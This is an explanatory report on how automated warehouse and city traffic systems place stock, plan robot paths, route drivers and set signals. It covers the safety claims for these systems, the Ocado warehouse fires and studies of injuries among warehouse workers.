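# Trustworthy AI in Warehouse Stock Placement and City Traffic Routing

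## Stock placement, traffic routing and what trustworthy means

Large warehouses and city road networks both depend on software that decides where things go. In a robotic warehouse, the software chooses which shelf will fill an order, which robot will fetch it and where to put the shelf afterwards. In a city, navigation services suggest routes to drivers, and signal controllers set how long each approach to a junction gets a green light. Engineers have long built such systems from optimisation methods and hand-written rules. They now also use machine learning, sometimes to forecast demand or congestion and sometimes to make the decision itself.

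Each decision in these systems affects the other robots or drivers. A robot in a narrow aisle holds up the robots behind it, and a driver who takes a side street lengthens the queue there. The system also has to decide in time, because the robots and cars keep moving while it computes. Both facts make it hard to say what "trustworthy" means for such a system.

### One order and one car journey

Warehouse and traffic systems both run on a control loop, a cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, estimates their state, decides and acts.

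*SOAR* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online retailer's warehouse with 861 shelves, 198 robots and 16 workstations, where people pick items from the shelves that robots bring them. The warehouse handles more than 13,000 orders a day. When an order comes in, the software scores each shelf for each workstation by dividing the number of ordered items the shelf holds by its distance from the workstation. The software keeps a shortlist of high-scoring shelves but doesn't commit to any of them.

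When a robot falls idle, a learned controller chooses which shelf it should fetch. The controller is a decision-making component whose behaviour comes from reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward), not hand-written rules. Once the robot has lifted the shelf, the controller chooses a workstation. After the picker has finished, the controller chooses either another workstation or an empty storage spot. The choice of storage spot is stock placement, and it determines how far the next robot must travel for the same goods. Each choice takes up to about 100 milliseconds, and a separate planner then finds a collision-free path within milliseconds. In a seven-day trial on the real warehouse floor, the average order took about 26 minutes from arrival to the end of picking, and almost all of that time was spent waiting, driving and picking.

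A navigation app collects positions and speeds from phones and vehicles, estimates the travel time on each city street and suggests a route to the driver. Whether or not the driver follows it, the car's speed feeds into the next estimate. In *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, a review of machine learning in transport and logistics, Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) point out that late data can cause such an app to recommend routes that no longer make sense.

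The traffic signals at each junction form a second loop, in which detectors register waiting vehicles, a controller extends or ends the green light, and the queue changes. The driver's braking is a third loop, which works in fractions of a second. Nobody controls the whole car journey in the way that one operator controls every robot in the warehouse.

### Layers of decision

No computer could settle all of these questions together in the time available, so engineers divide them into layers. *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets* (2025) describes a system with three layers. A central scheduler assigns each robot places to be and times to be there. A local planner turns that schedule into a path and a speed, based on how urgent the task is. Each robot's controller then computes its motion by model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly optimises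 a short stretch of future movement and carries out only the beginning.

Long-range planning takes hours, days or longer and covers stock levels, storage layout, signal plans and demand forecasts. Learned forecasts fit well here because staff have time to check them. Cinà and colleagues describe Foresight, a system that predicts traffic in England's West Midlands and can retrain its models on fresh data about once a week.

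Coordination of a fleet or a road network happens over seconds to minutes, and the methods are mixed. According to Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, industrial robot fleets commonly rely on handcrafted traffic rules such as zone control, in which a robot must reserve a stretch of floor before entering it. The safety logic of these rules is explicit and easy to certify, but they waste space because each reservation has to allow for the worst case, and scheduling can take tens of seconds with dozens of tasks. Cao's alternative still uses search and explicit precedence rules rather than a learned controller. Each scheduling round releases only a limited stretch of path to each robot, and the next round plans from the end of that stretch. Cao tested it in simulation and in a three-day warehouse deployment, and reports throughput gains of more than 30%.

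Amazon's published work shows a similar mix. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) uses A*, a classical search algorithm, to plan how to dig out a buried shelf. A slower outer loop adjusts the planner's cost settings. Because a change takes about four minutes to affect the number of shelves retrieved, the loop varies the settings gradually, over cycles of about 52 minutes. In simulation, this raised throughput by an average of 5.0% across different floors and fleet sizes. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, does use learning at this layer, but for forecasting. The company trained four models on the movements of its warehouse robots and tested their forecasts 60 seconds ahead. The most accurate model was off by 8.7 metres on average in position, and by 3.4% in the share of time robots lose to delays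 caused by other robots. The paper leaves better routing and fewer jams as goals for later work.

Controlling a single machine or junction takes milliseconds to seconds. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), which used ceiling and wall cameras to steer four robots, planning each route took about 14 milliseconds. Traffic signals change more slowly because pedestrians need time to cross and drivers need time to brake. A fixed-time signal follows a preset plan regardless of traffic, while an actuated signal lengthens or shortens the green based on the traffic its detectors pick up.

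*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that learned signal control reduced delay by 46.3% compared with a fixed-time plan and by 34.4% compared with actuated control, in a simulation of one junction with no neighbours. The smaller figure deserves more weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) objects that researchers mostly compare their controllers with fixed-time plans, which are not the prevailing practice on real streets, and often train and test on the same narrow range of traffic. It concludes that several problems hinder the deployment of these controllers.

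These papers do not cover every working site, but the systems they describe all limit learning in the same way. Even in the Geekplus warehouse, where a learned controller picks the destinations, that controller does not plan paths or prevent collisions.

### Trustworthy performance as a claim

A claim that a system is trustworthy is specific enough to test only if it states which hazard it concerns, under which conditions it holds, what rate of that hazard is tolerable, and what evidence supports it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as two robots approaching each other too fast to stop.

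In an invented example, the claim is that robots will approach each other too fast to stop at most once in a million robot-hours, provided the floor is dry, nobody is inside the fence and the wireless network is working. The evidence is brake tests, a proof about the path planner and a year of logs. A reader can dispute any part of this. The network condition matters especially because the claim does not cover periods when the network is down. Safety engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that standards expect a system to detect when it has left that domain and switch to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour.

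The camera-guided robots show how demanding the last two parts are. Four robots ran for 45 minutes, at most three robot-hours, and there were two collisions. Both happened when a robot failed to follow a tight curve. After the second, at minute 17, the engineers retuned that robot's controller and saw no more collisions in the remaining 28 minutes, which is less than two robot-hours. If collisions come at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per robot-hour, at 95% confidence. The repair may well have worked, but the test was far too short to support a claim about rare events.

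Four ideas often travel together under the word "trustworthy", and they can come apart.

Al-Refai and colleagues take their definition of safety from engineering practice, where it means freedom from unacceptable risk. A reliable system behaves consistently within its intended conditions and fails no more often than its use allows. The camera-guided fleet stopped twice more, at minutes 37 and 41, when the cameras misjudged a robot and the controller halted because it had no up-to-date position. Those stops were reliability failures, but halting was the safe response. A system can also be reliable but dangerous if it always meets its specification and the specification missed a case.

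In their week-long trial on the real warehouse floor, Tang and colleagues measured efficiency by shelves handled per workstation, order completion time, items picked per shelf visit and distance driven. All four measures were better than under the warehouse's existing heuristic, although the heuristic ran only in a digital twin, a simulation of the site fed with the same live orders. With 198 robots running for a week, the trial could also have provided some evidence about near misses, but none of the four measures counts them.

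Whether people trust a system is separate from whether it is trustworthy. Cinà and colleagues cite research in which 86% of users said they were likely to trust, and stay loyal to, companies that support ethical AI principles. That figure measures attitudes to companies. Staff can trust a dangerous robot or distrust a safe one, and their trust should be based on the evidence.

### Harms, deadlines and checks

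The most obvious harms are physical and direct. Robots can hit each other or a person, vehicles can collide at a junction, and a damaged battery can start a fire among the shelves.

These systems can also harm people who don't operate them. An ambulance may lose minutes because a routing service has filled the street it needs. In a warehouse, a scheduler that brings shelves faster also sets a faster pace for the picker. In the digital twin, the learned scheduler raised the flow from about 42 to 43.6 shelves per workstation per hour, and the items picked from each shelf from 1.32 to 1.40. Together, these increases mean that the person at the workstation would handle roughly a tenth more items an hour. The paper reports this as a gain, and it is one for the warehouse operator. Throughput figures can't show whether it harms the picker, because that depends on the starting pace, the breaks and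 the lifting.

Another concern is loss of service, when robots stop, orders wait, and traffic signals drop to a basic plan. Stopping is often the safe choice for one robot, but a long stop can cause indirect harm when it affects a pharmacy's supplier or a main road at rush hour. A claim about collisions alone would therefore leave out much of what matters.

A deadline is the moment by which a decision must arrive. It is hard if missing it can cause harm, and soft if missing it only lowers performance. The choice of the next shelf has a soft deadline. When Tang and colleagues ran a conventional solver that was too slow for the live order stream, the average order in the digital twin took about 35 minutes, against 27 under the existing heuristic. That delay would have made customers wait longer, but it would not have hurt anyone. A moving robot's position update has a hard deadline, so the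 camera-guided robots halted when an update was late. Their designers also made each robot wait two seconds at every goal to cover the longest planning time they had observed, although a typical plan took a hundredth of that. The longest possible planning time may be longer than any observed, and calculating it is a subject in itself.

Verification and validation both apply to all of this. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, for example that a robot halts within a set time of losing its position. Validation checks that the requirements and the system serve the real need. A robot that halts in time can pass verification but fail validation because it blocks a fire exit.

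### What researchers stress in each area

The review by Cinà and colleagues shows how far research covers these concerns. It treats trustworthiness as five properties: robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and sustainability. Sustainability here mostly concerns the computing and energy that a model uses. The review sorts published case studies by area. The table gives the number of studies under each property, and some studies appear under two.

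| Area | Robustness | Explainability | Fairness | Privacy | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Traffic management | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Public and multimodal transport | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traveller information, including route advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Freight and supply chain, including warehouses | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Emergency management | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

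The numbers are small and the sorting is rough (a paper that uses explainable AI to study heritage tourism is listed under privacy), but they show a gap between what the review recommends and what researchers have done. The review recommends that traffic management algorithms not favour some users or districts over others, but it lists no traffic study on fairness. It also recommends that route advice come with explanations drivers can understand, but it lists no studies on that either. The fairness studies in freight are about deliveries, including who gets served quickly and how platforms share income among couriers. Only three of the freight studies deal with warehouses. One is about training models jointly without pooling data, and two are about lightweight object detection. None deals with robots that block or hit one another, and the review itself lists warehousing among the neglected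 areas.

Safety arguably matters in route advice when a service advises thousands of drivers at once, because it can fill a street with traffic. The review says security and safety are not the focus there because the decision mainly affects the user's comfort, which is fair for one driver. But it also lists late emergency responses among the possible results of delayed data.

Safety is not among the five properties. The transport review mentions it, chiefly for vehicles and railways, but measures robustness by things such as how often attacks succeed and how much accuracy falls when the data change. A signal controller could do well in every column of the table and still hold an ambulance at a red light. Similarly, an operator who audits a warehouse against the five properties would never have to check how often its robots collide. Al-Refai and colleagues, who write about AI agents in power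 grids, vehicles and communication networks, put safety and respect for operating limits first among their five dimensions.

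## How a warehouse system places stock and moves robots

Where stock is placed determines which aisles fill with traffic, and the path planner then has to route every robot through them. Placement is therefore the first factor in how often warehouse robots meet, and so in how often they can jam or collide.

### Choosing a slot for each item

Storage assignment is the problem of choosing a slot for each item so that robots travel as little as possible. In the simplest version, each item needs a known number of trips an hour, each slot lies a known distance from the workstation, and no slot holds more than one item. The planner looks for the assignment that minimises

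total travel = sum over all items of (trips per hour × distance to the item's slot).

Sorting solves this version by putting the busiest item in the nearest slot, the next busiest in the next nearest, and so on. This assignment is best because whenever a busier item is farther away than a less busy one, swapping them reduces total travel. For example, if an item that needs 50 trips an hour is 30 m away and one that needs 40 trips is 20 m away, swapping them saves (50 − 40) × (30 − 20) = 100 m an hour.

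The method works only if the travel each item requires depends on its own slot alone, which isn't true when customers order items together. If toothpaste and toothbrushes are on the same shelf, a robot can bring both in one trip, so the best place for the toothpaste depends on where the toothbrushes are. When a robot or a person collects items one after another, the planner has to add a term for every pair of items, equal to the number of orders an hour that contain both multiplied by the distance between their slots. Mathematicians call this the quadratic assignment problem, and no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Sorting no longer finds the best arrangement, and even twenty items in twenty slots can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

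Congestion also makes one item's placement depend on another's, even when no customer wants both. For example, two items might need 50 and 40 trips an hour. A near aisle, 20 m from the workstation, has space for both but can carry only 60 trips an hour. A second aisle is 30 m away and has little traffic.

Putting both items in the near aisle minimises travel, with 90 trips of 20 m making 1,800 m an hour. But the aisle can carry only 60 trips an hour, so the queue grows by 30 trips every hour. A robot that joins after the first hour waits about half an hour, and one that joins at the end of an eight-hour shift waits four hours. If the item with fewer trips goes in the second aisle instead, travel rises to 50 × 20 + 40 × 30 = 2,200 m an hour and no queue keeps growing. At one metre per second, the extra 400 m adds about seven minutes of driving an hour across the whole fleet.

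Splitting the less popular item's stock between the two aisles, so that the near aisle carries exactly 60 trips and the far one 30, reduces travel to 2,100 m. But the near aisle then has no spare capacity, so when several robots arrive together, there is no quiet period in which to clear the backlog.

The best placement can change again when items are ordered together. If 35 of the 40 hourly orders for the quieter item also include the busier one, and both items fit on one shelf, the two items need only 55 trips an hour. The near aisle can handle that many trips, so travel drops to 1,100 m.

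This problem arises all day in a robotic warehouse. In the Geekplus warehouse, the stock layout shifts with demand as shelves return to new spots. The trial there tested all the controller's choices together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better placement.

### Finding paths for many robots at once

Multi-agent path finding means computing routes for many robots at once so that they don't collide. Researchers usually represent the floor as a graph, a set of cells with links between neighbours, and divide time into steps. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots may not be in the same cell at the same step, and two robots in neighbouring cells may not swap places, because they would meet head-on.

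Planning routes for a whole fleet is difficult because the robots' moves can combine in so many ways. On a square grid, a robot has up to five choices at each step (four directions or waiting), so a fleet of 198 has up to 5¹⁹⁸, or roughly 10¹³⁸, joint moves for a single step. A planner that must find the best combined routes can take far too long to direct a moving fleet.

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which Okumura and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives up on the best combined routes and plans one step at a time:

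1. The planner ranks the robots by priority. The top robot, A, requests the neighbouring cell closest to its goal.
2. If the cell is empty, A reserves it. If a lower-priority robot, B, is standing there, B temporarily inherits A's priority and has to choose its own next cell immediately. B may push a third robot in the same way.
3. If the pushed robot finds a cell, A keeps its reservation. If the pushed robot can neither move nor stay without a collision, A has to try its next-best cell. This is the backtracking. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) describes the two outcomes as "valid" and "invalid" replies.
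4. The planner goes on to the highest-ranked robot that still has no move. Once every robot has one, they all move together and the planner starts again.

In a two-by-two block of cells, robot A is in the top left, B is in the top right, C is in the bottom right, and the bottom left is empty. If A needs to move into B's cell, PIBT moves B into C's cell and C into the empty one, so all three robots shift one place clockwise. PIBT considers only a few options for each robot, which makes it fast enough for large fleets.

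Priorities change over time so that no robot waits forever. In *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020), a robot's priority rises a little at every step until it reaches its goal, and then drops. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains that the top robot eventually reaches its goal and moves to the bottom of the ranking, which guarantees that every robot gets a turn at the top and reaches its own goal at some point. The robots aren't guaranteed to all be at their goals at the same time, since one that has arrived may have to move away to let another through.

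### Layouts, stalled robots and deadlock

This guarantee holds only if the layout always lets the top robot enter the next cell on its route. A biconnected layout, in which the floor stays connected if any one cell is removed, is enough. Any two neighbouring cells then lie on a loop, so the robots that A pushes can shift around the loop, and the last of them can take the cell that A has just left.

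A dead-end aisle violates the condition. Suppose B and C are inside one and need to leave, while A, which has top priority, is at the entrance and needs to reach the far end. A pushes B, B pushes C, and C has nowhere to go. A stays at the entrance because backing away would take it farther from its goal, so B can't get out. The same thing happens at every later step because A keeps top priority until it reaches its goal. This is a deadlock, a state in which robots block one another and none can move.

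Shelf placement also affects whether a floor meets the layout condition, because many warehouse robots can drive under stored shelves when empty but not when carrying a shelf. Each stored shelf therefore blocks a cell for loaded robots, and a floor can meet the condition for empty robots but not for loaded ones. A planner that puts another shelf in a convenient gap might turn a loop into a dead end for loaded robots.

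Deadlock also depends on the rule for entering a cell. If four robots fill a loop of four cells and each must move to the next one, PIBT moves them all at once. Under zone control, none of them can ever move, because each is waiting for a zone that another still occupies.

Moving all four robots at once works only if every one of them moves. PIBT assumes there are no delays, but a robot can stall because of a flat battery or a jammed wheel. The robot behind it then has permission to enter a cell that is still occupied, so something outside the planner, such as a safety-rated stop, has to prevent the collision. Other robots cannot push the stalled robot out of the way, so the floor effectively loses that cell. A biconnected floor stays connected after losing one cell, but it may no longer be biconnected. For example, a ring that loses one cell becomes a corridor with two dead ends.

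The stalled robot also disrupts the ranking. Because it never reaches its goal, its priority rises until it is at the top, and it stays there. The other robots may well keep reaching their goals, but the argument that each of them gets a turn at the top no longer applies. Engineers can take the stalled robot out of the ranking and treat its cell as an obstacle, but they then have to check whether the remaining floor still meets the layout condition.

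Even a working robot can cause a milder form of the problem. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot may have to rotate on the spot before it can drive off, so its current cell can still be occupied one step after the planner has granted its request for the next one. Amazon's robots turn this way, and *DeepFleet* notes that classical planners often do very well with abstract robots but scale poorly once the model includes realistic motion.

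### Forecasting how the fleet will move

According to *DeepFleet*, Yan and Wu, and separately Veerapaneni and colleagues, proposed in 2024 to improve path planning by using a learned model's predictions of robots' next actions to guide a search algorithm. Amazon Robotics built the DeepFleet models to make such predictions at a much larger scale.

Its data come from two types of working floor. On storage floors, robots carry shelves, and the rows of stored shelves restrict where they can drive. On sortation floors, robots carry parcels to drop-off points, and jams can form when demand for a few of those points suddenly rises. The records include each robot's position, heading, goal and load.

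The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they use as input. The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. A fixed rule then moves the simulated robots one by one, and any robot that needs a cell reserved by another robot must wait. The robot-floor model also predicts actions, but gives each robot information about the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a video with one pixel per location and predicts the next frame. The graph-floor model represents the floor as locations joined by permitted moves and passes information along those links.

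Amazon tested the models' 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in share of time lost to congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
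| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model had less than half as much error in the timing of loading and unloading. The image-floor model did badly, and its simulated robots sometimes jumped large distances from one second to the next. The models differ too much in size and training data for the table to show which design is best, but it does show that including the whole floor in a model's input didn't make up for other weaknesses. The graph-floor model's position error was within about two metres of the leading model's, with roughly a seventh of the parameters. The team estimated from further training runs that a version with a billion parameters would need about 6.6 million recorded floor episodes.

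The last column concerns the share of time robots lose to congestion. If journeys that would take 80 seconds on an empty floor take 100 seconds in practice, that share is 20%. An error of 3.4% in the share is then about 0.7 of a percentage point, which is accurate enough to help someone plan a shift. But a forecast can get the total right and still be wrong about which aisle is congested, and neither column counts deadlocks.

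The position error is more of a limitation. The test aligns the predicted and real paths in time as closely as possible before measuring the gap, so a robot's error at a given moment may exceed 8.7 m. The forecasts could be good enough to spot a busy part of the floor, but they are much too coarse to decide which of two robots may enter a cell. The robot-centric model also learned by imitating movements that Amazon's existing software produced. If Amazon changed its routing because of the forecasts, the robots would start to move differently from those in the training data.

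Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* reported Amazon's claim that DeepFleet reduces robot travel time by 10%, while Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* described this as an improvement that DeepFleet will bring. The forecasting tests can't confirm either version, since they compare predictions with recorded movements. To support the 10% figure, Amazon would have to compare travel times with and without DeepFleet on similar floors with similar orders.

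### The fires at Andover and Erith

Ocado, a British online grocer, stores goods in dense blocks called grids, and its robots drive across the top. Dense storage keeps distances short, but without the aisles that separate the racking in a traditional warehouse, firefighters may be unable to reach the middle of a grid.

On 5 February 2019 a fire began in Ocado's warehouse at Andover, in southern England. The building had two grids, each about 120 m long, 80 m wide and 6 m high, which were not designed for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) puts the ignition at 01:41 and attributes it to electrical arcing while a robot was charging. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* adds that the fault set fire to a robot's plastic lid.

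The air-sampling detectors missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started. Crews fought it for four days but could not save the building.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's follow-up report, *OCADO FIRE FEBRUARY 2019* (September 2019), concluded that, given those contributory factors, the firefighters could not have saved the warehouse. The fleet had over 500 robots according to the July report, but over 1,000 according to the September one. According to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*, the company put its losses at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

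The fire service did not blame the software that placed stock or planned routes. A perfect path planner would not have prevented a charging fault, a failed detector or the decision to turn off the sprinklers. A safety claim for a robotic warehouse therefore has to cover the chargers, the building and the staff as well as the robots' movements.

The second fire, at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, in July 2021, may have had more to do with those movements. Ocado blamed a collision between three robots on the grid, though the London Fire Brigade at first called the cause unclear. If Ocado was right, fencing people out of the robots' area isn't enough to protect them, because a collision with nobody nearby can still start a fire in a building full of stock.

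### Injuries among warehouse workers

Robots can also affect worker injuries without touching anyone. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses and found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones at the robotic sites. The study appeared in *ILR Review* in April 2025.

"Severe" here means that the worker missed work, for example because of a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that may put someone on lighter duties without time off. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) attributes the contrast to how the job has changed, with robots taking over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting while the remaining workers repeat a smaller set of movements at a higher pace. Non-severe injuries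 rose especially sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

A 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would increase total injuries at any warehouse that started with more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. A company that tracked only lost working days would still see an improvement.

The study attributes the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work, and the evidence on pace supports this explanation without proving it. In thousands of online posts by Amazon workers analysed for the study, staff at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two or three times as high as elsewhere. Nobody has independently verified those posts. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) points out that the study can't show that any particular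 robot caused an injury. The study also draws partly on records from 2016 to 2019, before Amazon introduced several of its current machines, so the percentages may not describe its warehouses today.

An earlier investigation by the Center for Investigative Reporting found serious injuries to be 50% higher at robotic sites of the most common type, according to the BBC's *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'*. This seems to contradict the 40% figure, but both findings can be right because the two studies used different definitions of a serious injury. The Center counted any injury that led to days off or job restrictions, as NDTV explained, which includes many cases that Ravindran and colleagues class as non-severe. Amazon replied that its numbers were high because it encouraged staff to report even minor incidents.

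Amazon published its own comparison, in which robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable incidents and an 18% lower rate of lost-time incidents in 2022 (Retail Brew, 2023). The lower lost-time rate agrees in direction with the 40% fall in severe injuries. The lower recordable rate is harder to reconcile with the 77% rise in non-severe injuries, unless conditions had changed by 2022 or the two groups of sites differed in ways that a simple comparison misses.

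In a more recent reply, an Amazon spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the company's worldwide rate of recordable incidents had fallen by 43% between 2019 and 2025. Amazon also reports a 70% improvement in lost-time incidents. These figures could reflect real progress, but they combine robotic and conventional sites, so they can't show whether the gap between the two has closed. iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports that Amazon has also criticised a union coalition's findings on robotic warehouses for relying on old data. The same objection applies to the study by Ravindran and colleagues, and Amazon could answer it by publishing recent injury rates for each site, with severe and non-severe cases separated.

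## How a city system routes vehicles and sets signals

City software has less control over traffic than a warehouse planner has over robots. The planner can order a robot to wait or take a longer path, but navigation services suggest routes that drivers may ignore. Traffic signals control when vehicles may cross a junction, but not where they are going. Routes and signals also affect each other, because a longer green light speeds up traffic on a road, which attracts more drivers to it.

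### Route advice as a feedback loop

Drivers who follow a navigation service's advice add traffic to the recommended route and slow it down. The service then measures the lower speeds and may recommend a different route to the next drivers.

In 1952, John Wardrop, a British transport researcher, described two ways traffic could settle. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching to another route. In a system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. Giving every driver the quickest route pushes traffic towards user equilibrium, but total travel time can still be far from its minimum because a driver taking the quickest route may delay many others.

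The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every journey longer. In a common version of his paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes. Every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

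The city then builds a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and driving along it takes no time. The first driver to use it covers both narrow roads in about 40 minutes and saves 25, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, still less than the 45 minutes on the wide road. Everyone therefore ends up on both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody switches back because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

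The link can still reduce the average journey time. Total travel time is lowest when 500 drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 drivers and takes 22.5 minutes, and the average journey falls to about 64.7 minutes. Up to that point, each driver who switches to the link saves more time than the switch adds to everyone else's journeys combined. But the 500 drivers on the link need only 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 need 67.5, which is longer than before the city built it. To produce this result, a navigation service would have to send most of its users on a route that takes 50% longer than the quickest one, and they could see the quicker one on the map.

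### Old data and swinging traffic

Traffic doesn't always settle into a stable pattern. A simple model shows that Cinà and colleagues' warning about late data matters more when a service advises many drivers.

Suppose 1,000 drivers set out every ten minutes and choose between two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers who choose it, so an even split gives everyone a 20-minute journey. Six hundred drivers ignore a navigation app and split evenly. The other 400 follow the app, which recommends whichever road was quicker during the previous ten minutes.

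If the first road was slightly quicker, all 400 drivers who follow the app take it. That road now carries 700 drivers and takes 24 minutes, while the second carries 300 and takes 16. The app then sends the next 400 drivers to the second road, and the traffic keeps swinging between the two. Drivers who follow the app always take 24 minutes, while those who ignore it average 20. The advice does less damage when fewer drivers follow it. If only 100 did, the times would be 21 and 19 minutes.

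A more careful service could move only some of its users, say k drivers off the slower road for each minute of difference between the two. If the first road has 540 drivers and the second has 460, their times differ by 1.6 minutes. With k = 25, the service moves 40 drivers and the roads balance at once. With k = 50, it moves 80, which reverses the imbalance without reducing it. Above 50, the swings grow until one road has all the traffic the service can move. If the data are ten minutes older, this limit falls to 25. The service should therefore move fewer drivers per minute of difference when its data are older, even though drivers in a queue would prefer a faster response.

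The numbers in this model are invented. The model shows that old data and many drivers following the same advice are enough to make traffic swing between the two roads, but not how often real services cause this. To measure that, researchers would need to compare traffic counts on both roads with records of the advice drivers received, which the navigation companies hold.

### How an adaptive signal chooses a phase

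A signal phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as both directions of the main road. An adaptive controller estimates queues from detectors or cameras and chooses a phase. Before starting a new phase, it shows yellow, then red in all directions. In the simulations in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026), each change takes five seconds, so a controller that changed phase after every 15 seconds of green would spend a quarter of its time changing.

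SCOOT and SCATS, two older adaptive systems, collect detector data from across a network and send adjusted timings back to each junction. This keeps neighbouring signals coordinated, but a fault in the central system can disrupt a large area. The max-pressure rule needs no central system because each junction uses only data on its own queues and those on the roads leading out of it. Engineers adapted the rule from radio networks, where it determines which links should transmit.

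At each update, the controller takes three steps:

1. For each movement, it counts the vehicles waiting and subtracts a weighted average of the queues on the road ahead. The weights are the shares of drivers expected to make each onward turn. The result is the weight of that movement.
2. For each phase, it multiplies every movement's weight by its saturation flow, the rate at which vehicles cross when a queue has a green light. The sum is the pressure of the phase.
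3. It gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

For example, 20 cars are waiting to go north. On the road ahead, 16 cars are queuing to go straight on and 8 to turn left. Three-quarters of drivers usually go straight on, so the weighted queue ahead is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 14, and the northbound movement has a weight of 20 − 14 = 6. Another 12 cars are waiting to go east, with only 2 in the queue ahead, which gives a weight of 12 − 2 = 10. If both movements have the same saturation flow, the eastbound cars get the green light even though fewer of them are waiting, because the queue ahead of them is much shorter.

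### What the stability proof covers

In 2013 the engineer Pravin Varaiya proved that max-pressure has a property called maximum stability. A network is stable if its average total queue stays below some finite limit, however long it runs. Max-pressure keeps a network stable whenever some control policy could handle the demand with a little capacity to spare, and it does this without knowing the demand in advance.

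The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the queues. When a car moves from a queue of 20 to a queue of 14, the sum for those two queues falls from 400 + 196 = 596 to 361 + 225 = 586. The drop of 10 is close to twice the difference between the queues. This is why the rule uses differences, since the phase with the highest pressure reduces the sum about as fast as any phase can. New arrivals increase it again. Varaiya showed that the expected change in one step is never more than

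k − ε × (size of the queues),

where k and ε are positive constants. When the queues are long, this expression is negative, so they tend to shrink. Adding up the changes over many steps shows that the average size of the queues can't exceed k/ε in the long run.

That limit can be very high, because ε shrinks as demand approaches capacity. The theorem guarantees that the queues won't grow forever, but not that they will fit on the street. In Varaiya's model, a queue takes up no space and a road can hold any number of cars.

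The proof also assumes that each turning movement has its own queue, that a car joins the next queue as soon as it leaves the last one, and that the share of drivers making each turn is fixed. Al Asif and colleagues note that these shares actually vary with traffic, incidents and route choice. A navigation app that diverts drivers around a jam changes the shares during the jam, when their accuracy matters most for signal control.

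### When the road ahead is full

*Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) shows what can go wrong when roads have limited space. Suppose the road beyond a junction is full with 10 cars, and 15 cars are waiting to enter it. On the cross street, 8 cars are waiting to enter a road that already holds 12 but has plenty of room. The difference between cars waiting and cars ahead is 15 − 10 = 5 for the blocked cars and 8 − 12 = −4 for the cross street. The paper's version of the rule counts the negative difference as zero, so the controller gives green to the 15 cars, although none of them can move, and keeps the 8 cars at a red light when they could have gone.

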